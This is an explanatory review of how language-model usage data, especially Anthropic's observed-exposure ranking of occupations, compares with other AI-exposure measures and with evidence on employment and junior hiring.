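Earlier computers affected a different set of jobs. In their 2003 study, Autor, Levy and Murnane showed that computers replaced people in routine tasks and made them more productive in nonroutine tasks that depend on analysis or dealing with people. A task is routine if a programmer can write down the rules for it, as with adding up a column of figures or moving a part along an assembly line. Computers could not write a persuasive report because nobody could state the rules for doing it.

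As Steele and Cruz describe it, this wave of computerisation automated middle-income manufacturing and routine clerical jobs. Programmers, product designers and data analysts became more productive because computers did the routine parts of their work. The pay gap between more and less educated workers widened, and many less educated workers moved into low-paid service jobs.

Language models learn from examples, so people can use them for programming, analysis and report writing without first writing down the rules. These kinds of work were among those that gained most from earlier computers. Programmers now have the highest observed exposure, and market research analysts rank fifth. Many of the service jobs that less educated workers moved into, such as cooking, score zero.

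Yu's results point to the same change. Jobs with a higher β tend to give workers more freedom to decide what to do and in what order. The link between β and repetitive or machine-paced work is weaker, and the data are consistent with no link. Repetition, which was central to the earlier wave, is a poor guide to which jobs language models could speed up.

Clerical work was exposed to earlier computers and is exposed to AI too. Angelo writes that the computer made the data entry clerk obsolete, yet data entry keyers are still numerous enough to rank third. Earlier software could store and process the figures from a bill once someone had typed them in. Reading a bill with an unfamiliar layout was harder to reduce to rules, so people kept doing it. Language models can now do part of this remaining work. Factory work, which earlier computers also affected heavily, is mostly absent from the top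 of the ranking.

Autor, Levy and Murnane studied how work had changed over several decades, while observed exposure records what people did with one AI product over a few weeks. It shows that people use language models for educated work, but not whether the models will replace educated workers or make them more productive, as earlier computers did. Steele and Cruz found a small sign of higher productivity. Occupations with the most augmentative use of Claude paid up to about $7,000 a year more than those with the most automated use. But well-paid jobs may be harder to hand over to Claude, so the difference doesn't show that using Claude as a helper raises pay.

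Anthropic also removed the tasks that people already bring to Claude from each job and examined what was left. On average, the remaining work needed less education, the reverse of what happened when earlier computers took over routine tasks. Travel agents, for example, would no longer plan trips and work out their cost, but would still print tickets and collect payments. For property managers, the remaining work would need more education, because they would lose routine record-keeping but keep negotiations and meetings with boards.

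The exercise assumes that a task disappears from a job as soon as people use Claude for it, which is far from certain. It also measures skill by schooling, though Anthropic acknowledges that the two can differ. For example, connecting wires to a circuit breaker requires relatively little formal education but an electrician's expertise.

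## Whether other platforms and other measures rank the same jobs high

Most other measures also put computing near the top and food service well below it. Their rankings of clerical work differ, which includes Anthropic's second- and third-ranked occupations, and Microsoft's data put food service in the middle rather than at the bottom. The other measures share some of Anthropic's data or ratings, so their agreement with its ranking is weaker evidence than it seems.

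### Which jobs Claude's traffic over-represents

Platform selection is a serious objection to the ranking. Yin and Ogut test it by comparing Claude's traffic in February 2026 with US employment. The table gives their figures for the broad groups that contain cooks, lifeguards and the five highest-scoring occupations.

| Occupational group | Jobs from the ranking | Share of US employment | Share of Claude app conversations | Share of API traffic |
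|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | Computer programmers | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% |
| Office and administrative support | Customer service representatives, data entry keyers | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| Business and financial | Market research analysts | 6.7% | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | Medical records specialists | 6.2% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Food preparation and serving | Cooks | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
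| Protective service | Lifeguards | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Computing work appears in the Claude app about 120 times as often as food preparation, relative to the number of people who do each. This imbalance is a good reason to distrust small differences between programmers and everyone else.

But the imbalance doesn't explain most of the top five. Programmers are the only ones whose group is over-represented in the app. Office work is somewhat over-represented in API traffic, while business and healthcare work is under-represented in both the app and API traffic. Although an occupation can differ from its group, Claude's popularity with programmers alone is unlikely to explain why medical records specialists rank fourth.

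The figures also describe the subjects of conversations, not the users' occupations, so they can understate use by people such as managers, who often seem to bring Claude other kinds of work.

### What happens when Yin and Ogut reweight the score

Yin and Ogut correct for the imbalance by dividing each occupation's score by its over-representation:

reweighted score = score ÷ (share of conversations ÷ share of employment)

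The correction applies to detailed occupations, but the broad groups show how strong it is. An occupation with the computing group's ratio in the app would have its score divided by 9.5, while one with food preparation's ratio would have its score multiplied by about 12.6.

They then run the same employment analysis with the original and reweighted scores. The analysis uses 13.1 million records from the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, for 2015 to 2024 to compare how employment changed after 2022 in more and less exposed occupations. With the original Claude-based score, an increase of one standard deviation (about 13 points of observed exposure) is associated with employment 0.139 percentage points lower. With the reweighted score, the difference is 0.010 points, which is 93% smaller.

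Yin and Ogut apply the same correction to a score from Microsoft Copilot, whose users they consider more like the workforce. The estimate falls 42%, from 0.191 to 0.110 points, and remains statistically significant. They also repeat Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison of observed exposure with official job forecasts. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure went with projected ten-year job growth that was 0.70 points lower before reweighting and 0.38 points lower after it.

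Yin and Ogut treat 0.38 and 0.70 as the ends of a range that should contain the true figure. This assumes that people's choice of which of their own tasks to bring to Claude distorts the estimate in the same direction as the mix of occupations does. Nobody can check that assumption with current data.

The reweighted estimates are also imprecise. The 0.010-point estimate has a standard error of 0.045, so the data are consistent with employment effects of up to about 0.10 points. For projected job growth, the range within the margin of error is roughly 0.04 to 0.72 points, which includes the original estimate. The reweighting shows that these employment results are fragile, but it doesn't show that the true relationship is close to zero.

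The reversal that Yin and Ogut report between app and API data has a similar weakness. Higher exposure goes with lower employment when they rebuild the score from app conversations alone, and with higher employment when they use API traffic alone, but none of the API estimates is distinguishable from zero. Both channels give negative estimates when they use plain conversation shares instead of the rebuilt score.

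### Whether the objection applies to a score with a threshold

Yin and Ogut describe observed exposure as the 2023 capability rating weighted by each occupation's share of conversations. By that description, doubling the number of programming conversations would raise programmers' exposure, but it wouldn't raise their published score if the programming tasks had already passed the threshold.

Some of Yin and Ogut's results can't have come from the published scores. Customer service representatives rise 145 ranks in their reweighting, which is impossible from second place, their position in Anthropic's ranking. A version with conversation shares from February 2026 gives one occupation a score of 1.07, although the study's formula can't produce a score above 1. But the highest score in their baseline is 0.745, which is exactly the published score for programmers. They may have used the published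 scores in the regressions and a rebuilt version elsewhere, but that is a guess.

Either way, the division is hard to justify for a score with a threshold. Suppose a programming task has 2,000 observations. If Anthropic had sampled computing conversations in proportion to employment, the task would have about 210. It would still easily pass the threshold, and its coverage would be the same unless the balance between automated and augmentative use changed. Dividing the programmers' 74.5% by 9.5 would instead cut their score to about 8%, as if almost all of that use had disappeared.

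The correction also favours occupations that employ many people, and the top jobs after reweighting are all large ones: customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. Yin and Ogut acknowledge that if a measure consists only of conversation shares, their correction turns it into a ranking of occupations by employment. An occupation's size helps determine how many people AI could affect, but it doesn't make each worker more exposed.

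Employment is also not quite the right standard for AI use. In a December 2024 national survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, whose results Yin and Ogut reproduce, 47.9% of workers in computing jobs said they used generative AI at work, compared with 11.9% in a group that includes food and protective service. Computing would therefore produce far more than its share of employment in conversations even in a perfect sample of workers. When Yin and Ogut scale computing's share of conversations back to 3.4%, they remove real differences in use along with the distortion.

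The objection is much stronger at the bottom of the ranking, because who uses Claude affects whether a task reaches the threshold of 100 observations. If the sample were balanced by employment, a computing task that just reaches the threshold would have about 11 observations, and a food preparation task would have about 1,260. The threshold is therefore some 120 times as strict for food preparation tasks. Part of that difference is real, since cooks have less use for a language model, but part of it comes from who Claude's customers are.

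A kitchen task with only eight observations could pass the threshold in the balanced sample, which would raise its coverage from zero to at least 0.5. Cooks' score would then be positive but small, because little of their work is written. Platform selection could turn a low score into a zero, but it is unlikely to hide a score as high as the programmers'.

Matching conversations to tasks may add to the problem. Yin and Ogut cite work by Bick and colleagues (2026) showing that classifiers assign too many chats to generic tasks. In that work, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were matched to editing written materials or documents, a task found in occupations that employ 1.6% of workers. If a lifeguard asks a chatbot to tidy up an incident report, the request may be counted under an editor's task. Anthropic also matches conversations by content, so the same could happen with Claude.

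### Newer ratings of what AI can do

For their November 2026 paper, Mouchel and colleagues had seven openly available language models re-rate all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O*NET. The models judged whether a 2026 AI system that could browse the web and use ordinary office software would at least halve the time a task takes. This measure uses no platform data, so differences between platforms' users can't explain where it disagrees with Anthropic's ranking.

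For each task, the models received up to five passages from news articles and research abstracts, and six facts about working conditions in the occupation. They had to split the task into steps and base the rating on the steps that take up most of the worker's time. Mouchel and colleagues published a plain average of the seven models' ratings and a second version that weights the models to match Claude use as closely as possible.

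Across 756 occupations, the plain average of the new ratings has a correlation of 0.66 with observed exposure, and the version fitted to Claude use has a correlation of 0.69. The correlation for GPT-4's 2023 ratings is 0.64, but they have a built-in advantage because Anthropic uses them to decide which tasks can count. The plain average accounts for about 44% of the variation in observed exposure, so the two measures broadly agree but still differ a lot on individual jobs.

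The new ratings don't bring the order of the occupations closer to Anthropic's. The rank correlation is about 0.70 for the 2023 ratings and both new versions, and the slight improvement is in the distances between scores. This suggests that outdated capability ratings are not the main reason capability and use differ.

Some individual occupations' scores changed a lot. In the fitted version, market research analysts rise from 0.50 to 0.89 and paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86, while court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21. The analysts' new score makes their fifth place look much more reasonable. One of their tasks is to gather data on competitors' prices and sales methods. In 2023, GPT-4 rated this task as one for which a language model would need extra software, but the newer models rate it as one a general-purpose system could do alone.

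The new ratings probably offer less support for ranking customer service representatives and data entry keyers high. Office and administrative work is among the groups whose new ratings are furthest below their 2023 ratings. The rating instructions also give half credit to two examples that resemble the main tasks of these jobs. A tool that suggests replies to customer service agents while looking up the customer's account counts as needing extra software, and extracting text from scanned documents counts as needing image capabilities.

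Anthropic's method gives the same work more credit. The newer ratings give less credit for software that an employer would have to set up, whereas Claude's traffic comes from employers that have already set it up. If a company has connected Claude to its customer records, for example, its requests count as fully automated use. The same job can therefore score differently on the two measures even if the AI does the same work.

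Giving half credit to tasks that need extra software or image capabilities is a convention, but the new ratings are less sensitive to it than the 2023 ratings. The table shows how many US workers are in occupations with an average rating above 0.5 when those tasks get different amounts of credit.

| Credit for these tasks | 2023 ratings | New ratings, plain average | New ratings, fitted to Claude use |
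|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

The 2023 column changes most because the newer models put only 12% to 24% of tasks in this middle category, far fewer than GPT-4 did. More workers are classed as exposed under the new ratings than under the old ones if the category gets no credit, and fewer if it gets full credit. The amount of credit also affects the order of the occupations. The rank correlation between the old ratings and the fitted version is 0.92 with half credit and 0.54 with none.

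Fitting the ratings to Claude use makes exposure rise more steeply with pay. In the 2023 ratings, average exposure is 2.8 times as high in the best-paid fifth of workers as in the worst-paid fifth. The ratio is 3.9 in the plain average and 4.9 in the fitted version. Most of the change is in the worst-paid fifth, where average exposure falls from 0.177 to 0.127 and then to 0.086.

The gap in points is nearly the same in the 2023 ratings (0.32) and the fitted version (0.33). But a retraining programme that supported every occupation above 0.5 would reach 4.7% of the worst-paid fifth under the 2023 ratings and 0.5% under the fitted version.

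Fitting the weights to Claude data introduces a subtler form of platform selection. Most tasks score zero in that data, so the fit gives more weight to models with low ratings, and about half of the total goes to the most conservative of the seven. Mouchel and colleagues recommend a plain average of the seven models' ratings for measuring what AI can do rather than where people have adopted it.

The new ratings also have limitations. The seven models are fairly small and had to judge what larger systems can do. Each model rated each task only once, and the paper presents no human check as evidence for the ratings. The news articles also cover office work much better than manual work, which may lower the ratings of hands-on jobs.

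In their May 2026 paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel and colleagues argued strongly for giving models such evidence. When they raised a setting that makes a model's answers more random, more than 20% of ratings changed without the evidence and fewer than 1.6% changed with it. But a stable rating can still be wrong, and the November results are less favourable to the idea, because the evidence mainly lowered the scores and the models separated physical from non-physical tasks slightly better without it.

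### Copilot, ChatGPT and what workers report

Data from other AI products offer a more direct test of whether the ranking is specific to Claude. Microsoft researchers scored occupations from 0 to 1 using about 200,000 Copilot conversations from September 2024. Yin and Ogut report averages of those scores for broad occupational groups, along with figures for ChatGPT and the survey results from Bick, Blandin and Deming. The table below gives observed exposure for each occupation and the other measures for its whole group.

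| Occupation | Observed exposure | Copilot score | ChatGPT figure | Workers who used generative AI at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 74.5% | 0.295 | 57% | 47.9% |
| Customer service representatives | 70.1% | 0.262 | 40% | 18.5% |
| Data entry keyers | 67.1% | 0.262 | 40% | 18.5% |
| Medical records specialists | 66.7% | 0.120 | 44% | 30.2% |
| Market research analysts | 64.8% | 0.235 | 50% | 40.0% |
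| Cooks | 0% | 0.169 | 40% | 11.9% |
| Lifeguards | 0% | 0.123 | 40% | 11.9% |

The Copilot data give the best support for the upper part of the ranking. Of the 22 broad occupational groups, computing has the highest average score, sales is a close second and office work is third. These three groups contain seven of Anthropic's ten most exposed occupations. The Copilot data are a year older than Anthropic's and come from another company's users, so the match is unlikely to be due to something particular to Claude's customers.

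The Copilot results offer much less support for the zeros. Food preparation and serving ranks eleventh of the 22 groups, above both management and legal work. This doesn't mean that AI is more useful to cooks than to lawyers, because the food group includes waiters and hosts, who spend much of their time giving people information. The Microsoft researchers also matched conversations to work activities that many occupations share, so a job can score for an activity even when nobody in that job has used Copilot for it.

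The table's Copilot figure for medical records specialists is low because it is an average for their group in official statistics, which also includes doctors and nurses. Medical records specialists mostly do paperwork, so the group's average is a poor guide to their own score.

The ChatGPT column is almost useless for this comparison. It comes from a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues that published results for only five groups of workers, and customer service representatives, data entry keyers, cooks and lifeguards all fall into the same group. The figures appear to show how much of each group's ChatGPT use is for work. They can't be each group's share of all conversations, because they don't add up to 100%.

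Yin and Ogut find that higher exposure goes with slower projected job growth when they use Copilot's scores (1.50 points lower per standard deviation) but with faster growth when they use ChatGPT's (1.74 points higher). This contrast is weak evidence about whether the two products affect different jobs, because Copilot's scores distinguish hundreds of occupations, while the ChatGPT figures don't distinguish the second-ranked job from one that scores zero.

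The survey challenges the ranking more seriously. Only 18.5% of office and administrative workers said they used generative AI at work, slightly less than the 20.4% among construction, repair, factory and transport workers. Yet office work has one of the highest group averages for observed exposure. The survey took place in December 2024, and use among office workers may have grown since then. People in other jobs may also be bringing clerical tasks to Claude, or employers may be automating the work through the API without their office staff using AI.

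If the last explanation is right, low reported use of AI shouldn't reassure customer service representatives. A representative whose employer has moved half of the complaints to a chatbot can truthfully say in a survey that they don't use AI. The survey better shows which workers get help from AI, while API traffic may include work that never reaches them.

Differences in how measures rate clerical jobs probably also explain why exposure correlates positively with job growth on some measures and negatively on others. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that office and administrative employment will fall by 4.0% between 2025 and 2035, the steepest fall of any major group, while computer and mathematical employment will grow by 7.3%. A measure that rates clerical work as highly exposed will therefore tend to associate exposure with decline. The survey measure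 rates clerical work low and computing high, and Yin and Ogut find that each additional standard deviation of exposure on this measure is associated with projected growth 1.67 points higher.

### The Bureau of Labor Statistics' categories

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) alongside those projections on 27 August. It rates each occupation's exposure as low, moderate, high or very high relative to other occupations. According to TechInformed, 206 detailed occupations are in the very high category, including customer service representatives and web developers.

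The top category holds roughly a quarter of the occupations in the Bureau's classification, so it is too broad to test whether customer service representatives rank second or fiftieth. It does place them among the more exposed occupations, which the worker survey alone would not.

The Bureau's categories aren't an independent check on Anthropic's ranking, because Claude usage is one of the five outside sources the Bureau used to build them. The other four are Copilot usage and three estimates of what AI could do. Customer service representatives could hardly have reached the top category on Claude's data alone, but if Claude's users distort Anthropic's ranking, they also distort the Bureau's categories a little.

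The Bureau says the categories don't distinguish automation from augmentation and aren't forecasts of employment, wages or the replacement of workers. For example, it projects that the number of customer service representatives will fall by 5% by 2035 and the number of web developers will grow by nearly 4%, although both are in the very high category.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections aren't independent of exposure scores. The Bureau used published scores to choose which occupations to study for effects of AI, according to its slides, *BLS approach to generative AI's impact on employment projections*. It began with scores from 2021 and later switched to those of Eloundou and colleagues, which are also part of observed exposure. This shared source may explain some of the link between observed exposure and projected job growth.

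The shared source probably doesn't explain the whole link. Yin and Ogut note that Massenkoff and McCrory found no such link for the 2023 ratings alone. The Bureau also says it adjusts its projections for new technology conservatively, when there is convincing evidence of a lasting change.

### Seven measures and the assumptions behind them

In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz compare observed exposure with six other measures. Much of the disagreement among them comes from what each one counts as AI. Frey and Osborne (2017) labelled 70 jobs by hand as automatable or not, then used nine job features, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, to extend the result to 702 jobs. Their measure reflects the expectation at the time that machines would take over routine manual and office work but struggle with anything creative.

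Webb (2020) compared task descriptions with the wording of AI patents. This method favours jobs affected by physical inventions, which companies tend to patent, over jobs that a general language model could help with. Felten and colleagues (2021) had 2,000 people judge whether ten uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition, could help with each of 52 human abilities. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) had people rate work activities against 23 criteria, but the resulting scores differ little between occupations, ranging from 2.83 to 3.91 on a scale from 1 to 5.

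Steele and Cruz find that exposure rises with pay and job complexity in the measures published since 2020, so Anthropic's ranking is not unusual in giving high scores to white-collar work. But some of those measures overlap. The seven also include the ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, and Steele and Cruz's own measure uses Claude data from one of the two months used in Anthropic's ranking.

A different assumption is enough to remove the zeros. Steele and Cruz assume that AI could do 80% of the tasks people most often bring to Claude and 5% of tasks that never appear there, on the grounds that it can offer useful tips for almost anything. They average the result with a score based on ChatGPT use. The lowest-scoring occupation then scores 15.8%, compared with zero in Anthropic's ranking. Nobody observed AI doing that 15.8%, so it is no better evidence about cooks than the zero.

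The ChatGPT half does little to separate occupations. OpenAI's published data cover only O*NET's 41 broad activities, and most jobs involve many of them, so every occupation gets a ChatGPT score between 27% and 40%. There also seems to be an error, because the method Steele and Cruz describe can't produce a score above 30%.

The activities people use AI for are more informative than the scores. People often use both Claude and ChatGPT for creative thinking, working with computers and documenting information. The last two are central to programming, data entry and medical records work. People also use ChatGPT heavily to get and interpret information and to make decisions, which would fit the work of market research analysts. They rarely use either product to care for others, negotiate or direct other people's work.

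A ranking based on ChatGPT data would probably put many of the same jobs near the top, perhaps with analysts and managers somewhat higher than in Anthropic's ranking. OpenAI would need to publish its data task by task for anyone to check this.

### Whether Anthropic has updated the scores

Anthropic has released newer usage data since March 2026, including the February 2026 figures that Yin and Ogut analysed, but it does not appear to have published new observed exposure scores. Mouchel and colleagues were still using the March scores in November.

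Updating the ranking immediately with the February 2026 data would probably have changed little. Yin and Ogut sorted occupations into quartiles by their share of app conversations and found that 85.5% stayed in the same quartile between November 2025 and February 2026, and none moved by more than one. Over the 14 months from December 2024 to February 2026, however, 42% changed quartile. Observed exposure scores, which use a threshold, should vary less than these shares of traffic.

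An update would also have to account for the fixed threshold of 100 observations per task. If Anthropic sampled twice as many conversations, more tasks would pass the threshold and scores would rise even if nobody had changed how they work. To compare two editions fairly, Anthropic would need to keep the sample the same size or raise the threshold in proportion.

Replacing the 2023 capability ratings with newer ones might lower scores rather than raise them. The fitted version of the ratings from Mouchel and colleagues moves only 170 of the 8,036 pairings that GPT-4 had rated unexposed out of that category. It moves 3,684 pairings into the category, including about 440 with measurable Claude use. Among them is recommending products to customers according to their needs, a task of wholesale sales representatives, who rank sixth.

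## Employment records: what has happened in the high-scoring jobs

Employment records show no widespread job losses in the high-scoring occupations, but several studies suggest that employers are hiring fewer young people into them. Massenkoff and McCrory compared their score with official job forecasts, unemployment and hiring. Other economists have examined payrolls, job advertisements and firms that adopted AI, and they disagree about how much of the fall in hiring AI has caused.

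### Official job forecasts

The first test uses forecasts rather than employment records. Massenkoff and McCrory compared their observed exposure scores with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of how employment in each occupation will change between 2024 and 2034. They fitted a straight line to the data, giving more weight to occupations that employ more people. Projected growth is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in exposure.

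On that line, employment of programmers would grow about 4.5 percentage points less than employment in an occupation that scores zero. But individual forecasts can be far from the line. It puts programmers and medical records specialists only half a point apart, while the Bureau's forecasts for the two differ by 13 points. The study's chart shows less scatter because it averages the occupations in 25 groups. Massenkoff and McCrory call the relationship slight.

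β, the theoretical capability score, shows no such link by itself, so knowing which tasks people bring to Claude seems to add information. However, Yin and Ogut's reweighting roughly halved the link. The forecasts also have a modest record. Massenkoff found in 2025 that the government's past forecasts usually got the direction right but added little to a simple extension of earlier trends. A projected decline may therefore partly continue one that began before language models.

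### Unemployment since the release of ChatGPT

The second test uses the Current Population Survey, which records unemployed people's last jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory calculated the unemployment rates of the top quartile and the zero-exposure group, then checked whether the gap between them changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a method called difference-in-differences. In a hypothetical example, if unemployment rose from 3% to 3.5% in the top quartile and from 5% to 5.4% in the zero-exposure group, the estimated effect would be 0.1 percentage points.

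Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes anything that affects both equally, such as a general slowdown, but not events that affect them differently. The two groups differ a lot in pay and education, and their unemployment rates moved far apart in the pandemic. A boom in office work could in principle hide job losses from AI.

The average change in the unemployment gap since ChatGPT's release is slightly positive but indistinguishable from zero. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that the test could detect a change of about 1 percentage point. At an unemployment rate of 3%, the exposed group in the survey sample probably includes just a few hundred unemployed people each month. The gap therefore moves somewhat by chance, and a small effect of AI could not be told apart from that random movement.

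The top quartile contains roughly 40 million workers, so a one-percentage-point rise in its unemployment rate would mean about 400,000 more unemployed people. If all of the roughly 120,000 US computer programmers lost their jobs and failed to find others, the rate would rise by about 0.3 points, which the test would probably miss. The result is good evidence against mass unemployment among exposed workers but provides very little evidence about the top-ranked occupation.

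Massenkoff and McCrory give two examples of job losses they could detect. If the most exposed tenth of workers all lost their jobs, unemployment in the top quartile would rise from 3% to 43%. A white-collar version of the 2007–2009 recession, in which US unemployment doubled, would raise the quartile's rate from 3% to 6%.

They also moved the cutoff for the exposed group from the median to the 95th percentile, looked separately at workers aged 22 to 25, and replaced the survey with records of unemployment insurance claims. None of these checks showed a clear effect. With the different cutoffs, the estimates were flat or showed lower unemployment among exposed workers.

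Unemployment is a narrow measure of harm because it leaves out people who take a worse job or stop looking for work. Massenkoff and McCrory chose it because fewer job advertisements in one occupation may do little damage if openings in a related one increase.

McCrory had not changed his mind by July 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he published an essay arguing that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. His conclusion is hard to reconcile with warnings from Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, so it is too early to conclude from the employment records that Amodei was wrong.

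### New jobs for workers aged 22 to 25

The third test measures hiring. The Current Population Survey interviews the same people in successive months, so Massenkoff and McCrory could count the 22- to 25-year-olds who reported a job they hadn't had the month before. They then separated new jobs in the top quartile of exposure from those in the zero-exposure group.

About 2% of young workers started a job in a zero-exposure occupation each month, and that rate stayed stable. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, and its average since ChatGPT's release was 14% lower than in 2022. The two rates only separate visibly in 2024, so that average includes more than a year with little difference, and the recent fall is probably larger than 14%.

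The 14% estimate is barely statistically significant, and Massenkoff and McCrory examined several outcomes and groups, which makes it more likely that at least one result would be significant by chance. They found no such fall among workers over 25. That fits the idea that AI does the simple tasks employers used to give beginners, but beginners also tend to suffer first when firms stop hiring for other reasons.

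Massenkoff and McCrory offer other explanations. The young people who didn't start exposed jobs may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or returned to education. People also make mistakes when they describe their jobs to interviewers, and a description that changes from one month to the next can look like a new job.

Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations hasn't risen, which is consistent with the fall in hiring. A graduate looking for her first job has no previous occupation, so the survey can't place her in the exposed group. If she stops looking and goes back to university, she isn't counted as unemployed.

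### The payroll evidence

Payroll records cover far more people than the survey. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the US, covering millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms. The November 2025 version reports that between late 2022 and September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 6%, while employment of older workers in those occupations grew by 6% to 9%.

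The headline figure is larger, a 16% decline relative to young workers in the least exposed occupations. It comes from comparing changes in more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, which removes effects shared by all the firm's staff, such as a hiring freeze caused by poor sales or expensive loans.

Economists at Google had blamed the decline on interest rates rather than AI, according to Fortune (2026). The comparison within firms addresses much of that objection but not all of it, because high interest rates might lead a retailer to cancel a software project while keeping its warehouse running. The resulting fall in junior programming jobs would then look like an effect of AI.

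Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested other explanations for the decline, and it remains when they leave out computer occupations, technology firms or jobs that people can do remotely. Exposure also barely predicted young people's employment before language models were widely used, even during the pandemic. Pay has diverged little, so the adjustment has come through the number of jobs.

They also found that young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, but grew in those where its use is most augmentative. This is the best outside support for Anthropic's decision to give augmentative use less weight when calculating observed exposure, although it doesn't show that half is the right weight.

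Customer service representatives, who rank second in observed exposure, are one of the main examples in the payroll study. Employment of the youngest representatives fell, but SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that employment of older ones held fairly steady or grew. Total employment in the occupation can therefore change little even when employment of its youngest workers falls.

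In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the records to June. They found no widespread job displacement across the economy, but the gap for young workers had widened to 19%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19% is a shortfall relative to young workers in less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of young workers' jobs disappeared. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, for example, a 19% gap would mean a fall of about 11% in the exposed ones. The 19% may also have been calculated differently from the earlier 16%, so the three-point difference isn't a precise measure of the change.

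The payroll results and the survey result are reasonably consistent. Most people aged 22 to 25 started their jobs recently, so a fall in hiring soon reduces the number of them employed. But the payroll study sorts occupations using the 2023 capability ratings and earlier Claude data, so it tests the March ranking only indirectly. Yin and Ogut used the March scores with employment data to 2024, but the link they found nearly disappeared after reweighting.

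### The case for remote work

Remote work may have worsened young people's prospects in office jobs. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the US, UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Jobs that people can do remotely also tend to be exposed to AI, so researchers who account only for AI exposure can mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI.

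When Lambert and Schindler considered exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, each predicted the decline in junior hiring. In occupations two standard deviations higher on either measure, the junior share of new hires fell by about 5 percentage points more by 2025, and the share of advertisements asking for no more than three years' experience fell by about 3 points more. When they included both measures in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

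They give the example that, relative to construction carpenters, remote work has shifted about one in 20 new hires for financial analyst jobs from a junior to a senior worker. Financial and investment analysts rank seventh in observed exposure, so under the ranking this change would look like a possible effect of AI.

Lambert and Schindler explain the effect with a model of what a junior worker is worth to a firm:

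value of a junior = (output − supervision cost − pay + λ × value of a senior) ÷ (r + λ + δ)

Here λ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, δ is the rate at which they leave, and r is the discount rate, which makes future gains count for less. Remote work makes supervision more expensive and slows learning, which lowers λ.

In an invented example, a junior's output just covers her pay and supervision, a senior is worth 100, δ is 0.2 and r is 0.05. The junior is worth 50 if λ is 0.25, but only 37.5 if slower learning cuts λ to 0.15. If juniors and seniors cost the same to recruit, this drop reduces the junior share of hiring in the model from 33% to 27%. The example shows how a firm can shift its hiring away from juniors even if no machine does their work. AI could produce the same shift by lowering the value of a junior's current output, so a fall in junior hiring alone isn't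 enough to identify the cause.

The timing supports the remote-work explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* stresses that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. It also argues, much as Schubert does, that remote work made office jobs easier to hand over to AI. If so, remote work and AI could each explain part of the decline.

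Other research suggests something similar. Temple University (2026) describes a study by the economist Joshua Mask that found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI. Fortune (2026) reports research that traces the entire relative rise in youth unemployment to fields where remote work is possible. Most of those fields are also exposed to AI, so this finding can't easily separate the effects of the two.

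The payroll study seems to contradict this, since the decline it found remains when remote jobs are excluded. But the studies measure different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young employees in the US, while Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of hiring in four countries. Lambert and Schindler also say their results don't rule out large effects of AI on the labour market.

Another concern is that Lambert and Schindler measure AI exposure with 2023 ratings, which are a poor guide to the tasks people actually use AI for. Measurement error of this kind tends to make a cause look weaker than it is. They simulated the problem and concluded that the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain their result. They also showed that firms and regions that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors, which is more direct evidence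 than an exposure score.

Remote work probably explains a good part of the early decline. It is a less obvious explanation for a gap that kept widening up to June 2026, unless remote work kept spreading or firms were slow to react to it. Repeating the same test with observed exposure and the 2026 payroll records would help settle the question.

### What happened at firms that adopted AI

In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) looked at which firms use AI instead of which jobs it could affect. They combined an official Danish survey of firms' technology use with monthly records of every wage payment in the country. They followed firms that first reported using AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its trend in 2021 and 2022.

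Compared with firms that didn't use AI, employment at firms that adopted it was 6% below its earlier trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. The gap arose because adopters hired fewer people, not because they laid people off. Their employment in AI-exposed occupations fell about 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. Adoption didn't affect wages.

Among firms that adopted AI, only those with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees shrank relative to their trend. Larger adopters kept their total staff on trend but moved jobs from exposed to less exposed occupations. The effect was too small to show in Danish employment as a whole. Exposed industries lost jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to firms adopting AI.

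They don't claim that AI caused the difference. A firm that plans to grow with fewer people may adopt AI and stop hiring as part of the same strategy. Adopters may also have used more remote work, in which case the problem that Lambert and Schindler describe would apply here too.

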